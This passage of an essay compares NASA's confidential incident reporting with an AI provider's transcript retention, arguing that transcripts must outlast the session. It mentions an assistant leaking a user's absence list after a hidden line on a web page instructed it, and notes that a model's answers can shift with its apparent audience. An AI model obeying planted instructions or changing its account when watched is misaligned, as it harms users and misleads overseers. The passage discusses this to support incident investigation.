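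A provider that reduces every transcript to labels at the end of the session removes the details before anyone can ask about them. If the provider followed NASA's sequence, it would keep Marta's transcript sealed until an investigator had found the cause. It would then write a short account without names or exact times, and destroy the key. In that account, the provider could explain that a hidden line on a web page had caused the disclosure.

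The comparison works less well for failures that users don't notice. A pilot knows that something went wrong and can answer questions, but Marta didn't know that the absence list had been sent. Questioning the assistant afterwards is a poor substitute, because a model's answers can change with its apparent audience. The transcript may be the only reliable record, so it has to last until someone discovers the problem. NASA's analysts start when a report arrives, whereas Anthropic's 30 days start with the session, whether or not anyone has noticed a failure.
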